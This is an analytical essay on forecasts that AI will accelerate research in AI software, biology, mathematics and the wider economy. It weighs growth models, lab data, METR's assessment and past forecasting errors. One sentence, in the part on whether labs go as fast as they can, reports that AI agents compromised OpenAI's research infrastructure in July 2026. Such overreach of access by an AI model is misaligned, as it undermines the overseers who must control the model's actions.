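Amodei and Jones could both be right. If biology supplied a twentieth of economic growth and advanced ten times as fast while nothing else changed, growth would at first be 1.45 times its old rate, which is within Jones's range. But they disagree about biology itself. Jones said in April 2026 that AlphaFold would help with cancer drugs but would not make discovering them anything like ten times as fast.

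### Forecasts for AI software

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met Altman's first date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By that definition the claim is reasonable, but the intern needs a lot of supervision. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) gives later figures for October, when agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13% in March, and at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23%. Reliability also varied with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run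 checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

The date for a full AI researcher is harder to judge. Agents' odds of success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose 3.6-fold between March and October. If they kept rising at that rate until March 2028, agents would succeed at about 92% of such tasks. But this estimate extrapolates from two points, and researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate. A researcher also has to keep a project going for months and decide what to try next. In August, high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

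Measures of how much agents work are a poor guide to the pace of progress. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much OpenAI delegates, not how many researchers the agents could replace. In a slightly more informative survey of 101 people, the median respondent would accept a hypothetical trade of 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents. If a team's output depends on its headcount, that trade makes sense only if agents make each remaining person at least 1.7 times as productive.

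The best evidence on pace comes from METR's outside assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

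It is possible to compare this figure with Jones's model, because Anthropic has also estimated its automation share. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, weighted by how long the work would take people, compared with under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Suppose AI did all of that work instantly and for free, nothing else improved, people accounted for two thirds of research spending and θ was −1. Then

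speed-up = 1 / (1 − 0.26 × 2/3)² = 1.46

The model's figure would be lower still if chips take up more than a third of Anthropic's research budget, as they probably do. METR's higher estimate suggests that Claude also helps with work that people lead, or that the bottlenecks in AI research are weaker than a θ of −1 implies. Either would support forecasts of faster progress in AI software than Jones's usual assumptions allow.

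*AI 2027* requires much more than this. AI could go from automated coding to superintelligence within about a year only if feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself and a shortage of chips is not a serious obstacle. The evidence does not settle whether either condition holds. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and by July they thought 75% was closer. At 65%, the transition to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it somewhat.

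That is an impressive record for such a bold scenario, but it covers a period when growth in chips and staff could still drive much of the progress, so it does not test how strong the feedback will be once AI does most of the research.

These forecasts also assume that laboratories will go about as fast as they can. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. Security restrictions in August cut the number of chips used for its most advanced class of models by another 59% in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of that drop, so restrictions on one model may not slow a laboratory much. A deliberate slowdown across the industry would matter more. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes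 for one.

### Forecasts for biology, all of science and growth

Amodei expects AI to direct nearly everything biologists do, including experiments that people or robots carry out on its instructions. In Jones's model, an experiment that needs human hands counts as a human task even if AI designed it. With θ at −1, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over more than half of the tasks humans now do. Without taking over that many, AI could achieve the same speed-up only by designing much more informative experiments, so that biologists needed far fewer of them.

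Fewer experiments would help least where each discovery depends on the previous one. A drug typically takes 13.5 years from the choice of a target to approval, so 50 years is enough for nearly four generations of drugs, each building on what doctors learned from the last. Fitting them into ten years would leave 2.7 years for each, but the three phases of human trials alone now take 6.5 years. Companies could produce more treatments by testing far more drugs at once, but they would still have to wait as long for each result.

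Amodei's forecast is therefore more plausible for knowledge of cells and proteins than for treatments. For treatments to improve ten times as fast, regulators would probably have to accept early signs of benefit instead of long trials.

A century of progress in a decade would require similar changes in most fields at once, including those that depend on large machines, field seasons or construction. Scientists would also have to hand over far more of their work to AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, while requests for AI to do research on its own from start to finish made up 0.4%. Scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or changes, and did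 so more often when the task needed more expertise.

These messages are a poor guide to what AI could do, since scientists may use other tools for long tasks and their habits may change quickly. They do show that scientists can widely use AI for reading and writing while automating very little of their research. In the accompanying survey, 52% of scientists named a shortage of time or staff as a constraint, 44% a shortage of funding, and 26% difficulty in validating or reproducing results. Better AI could directly relieve the shortage of staff, but it would have less effect on funding and might make validation harder by producing more results to check.

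Jones's range for economic growth requires much less automation. Under the assumptions of the Anthropic calculation, AI would have to take over 13% to 28% of human research tasks. Anthropic has already reached that level by its own measure, but few other organisations are likely to be close. AI would also have to take over tasks in most of the fields that drive growth, and then keep improving, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas.

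### Relieving the burden or replacing researchers

AI could produce some of these speed-ups just by relieving the burden of knowledge. Stopping half of the decline in research productivity would make research about 1.3 times as productive after ten years as it would otherwise be, and stopping all of it would make research about 1.7 times as productive. A system that helps people learn, read widely and work outside their specialty could therefore bring growth into Jones's range, if the burden causes enough of the decline and the literature does not grow too fast for the system to keep up.

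The scientists' expectations fall partly within that limit. They estimated that their present work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, averaged over eight kinds of task. Much of what they use AI for is reading and learning, which directly relieves the burden of knowledge. But for a discovery to arrive 3.3 times as fast, AI would also have to do a good part of the research.

The larger forecasts depend almost entirely on AI replacing researchers. Altman's goal of an AI researcher, for instance, has little to do with making human researchers more knowledgeable. Evidence about the burden is therefore weak evidence about these forecasts. If economists found that the burden had caused hardly any of the fall in research productivity, Jones's range would become somewhat less likely, but the case for *AI 2027* would not weaken. If robots remained clumsy for 20 years, that would rule out a tenfold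 speed-up in most laboratory sciences, but AI could still usefully relieve the burden.

### Whether past errors carry over to science

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd, a writer on AI who is more bullish than most, also underestimated it.

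| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
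| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

The forecasting errors were smaller for outcomes further from the laboratory. Forecasters were off by years on mathematics tests and by months on revenue, but they were about right on the economy as a whole. This pattern would be expected if AI's abilities improved faster than people thought while the bottlenecks between those abilities and the economy stayed in place. The pattern could also arise because an economy needs years to respond, in which case 18 months would be too short to see an effect whether or not the bottlenecks remained.

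In mathematics, the error did carry over to research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that resolves the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years ahead of that estimate. A proof needs no experiments, so AI could produce one as soon as it could do the thinking.

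Elsewhere, better AI mainly raises the automation share. A forecast for chemistry or economics that uses an old estimate of what AI can do at a desk is probably too low. But Todd's comparison is not evidence about how long a clinical trial takes or how closely one research task depends on another. One of the two mistakes he found in his own forecasts, which would not arise in forecasting the length of a drug trial, was to misread low test scores, where going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

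Trends in software may still help predict when other desk work will change. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that other domains show similar exponential trends from very different starting points. If AI could handle tasks in some field only a hundredth as long as in software, and that length also doubled every seven months, the field would be just under four years behind. So a surprise in software today may signal one a few years later in, say, data analysis for ecology, though not in the fieldwork.

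People who think AI is overhyped can point to a different record, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks 12 prominent public predictions. Of the five settled by August 2026, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that it would make radiologists obsolete.

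We can't conclude much about forecasters in general from five hand-picked predictions. Still, they fit the pattern in Todd's table, since the successful prediction was about a test and most of the failed ones were about workplaces. Todd also found that events company leaders expected within six months took between six and 18. If the same ratio applied to the 29 months between Altman's forecast and March 2028, OpenAI would have its AI researcher between March 2028 and early 2033.

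### Ranges by field

The ranges below are judgements, not the output of a model. They compare the rate of progress at the end of 2028 and of 2036 with the rate each field would have had without AI. Each range is meant to contain the true figure about 80% of the time.

| Field | End of 2028 | End of 2036 | Assumption that moves the range most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | 1.5 to 4 times | 1 to 10 times | How far better experiments make up for a shortage of chips |
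| Solving precisely stated mathematical problems | 3 to 30 times | 10 to 100 times | How much computing power companies spend on mathematics |
| Mathematics that people understand | 1.2 to 2 times | 1.5 to 5 times | Whether AI can shorten and explain its proofs |
| Laboratory biology and chemistry | 1.1 to 1.5 times | 1.3 to 4 times | How much bench work robots take over |
| New medicines reaching patients | 1 to 1.1 times | 1.2 to 2.5 times | How many drugs pass Phase II |
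| Productivity across the economy | 1 to 1.2 times | 1.1 to 2 times | How quickly organisations hand tasks to AI |

The lower end of the range for AI software in 2028 is the bottom of METR's confidence interval. The upper end comes from Jones's model with θ at −1, assuming that people account for half of a laboratory's research spending and AI takes over all their work. The range for 2036 starts lower because a burst of progress before then could have used up many of the easier ideas. Self-accelerating progress could exceed the upper end, at least for a while.

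Mathematics has two rows because AI can already solve problems much faster than people can learn from the solutions. Speed also brings some errors. OpenAI released a large set of results on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Computer checking prevents such mistakes. If AI became good at finding short, clear proofs, the figures for mathematics that people understand could rise a good deal.

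For laboratory science to go 1.3 times faster, AI and robots would have to take over about a fifth of human tasks. For it to go 4 times faster, they would have to take over about three quarters. Both estimates again assume that θ is −1 and that other equipment does not improve. Automating desk work alone could be enough for the smaller speed-up. The larger one would need robots that can do most ordinary bench work, and experiments with a single protein or a predictable chemical reaction do not yet show that they can.

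AI will have little effect on the medicines approved by 2028, because nearly all of them are already in trials. By 2036, AI could have influenced drugs from the start of their development. If the high Phase I success rate of AI-designed drugs held up and half of those that reached Phase II passed it, the same number of drugs entering trials would produce about 2.4 times as many approvals. If Phase II success rates stayed as they are, there would be about 1.5 times as many approvals, or fewer if many companies were slow to adopt the new methods.

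The range for the whole economy is slightly wider than Jones's at both ends. Its lower end allows for slow uptake and for sectors that AI hardly improves. The faster simulation by Charles Jones and Tonetti, in which growth passes 6% by 2030, lies well above the upper end. AI had no large effect on GDP by late 2026, so reaching that growth rate would require a very abrupt change within four years. AI could still bring growth above the range by 2036 if it took over most physical work as well as most research. How fast companies can build and deploy robots would then matter more than anything that happens in research laboratories.
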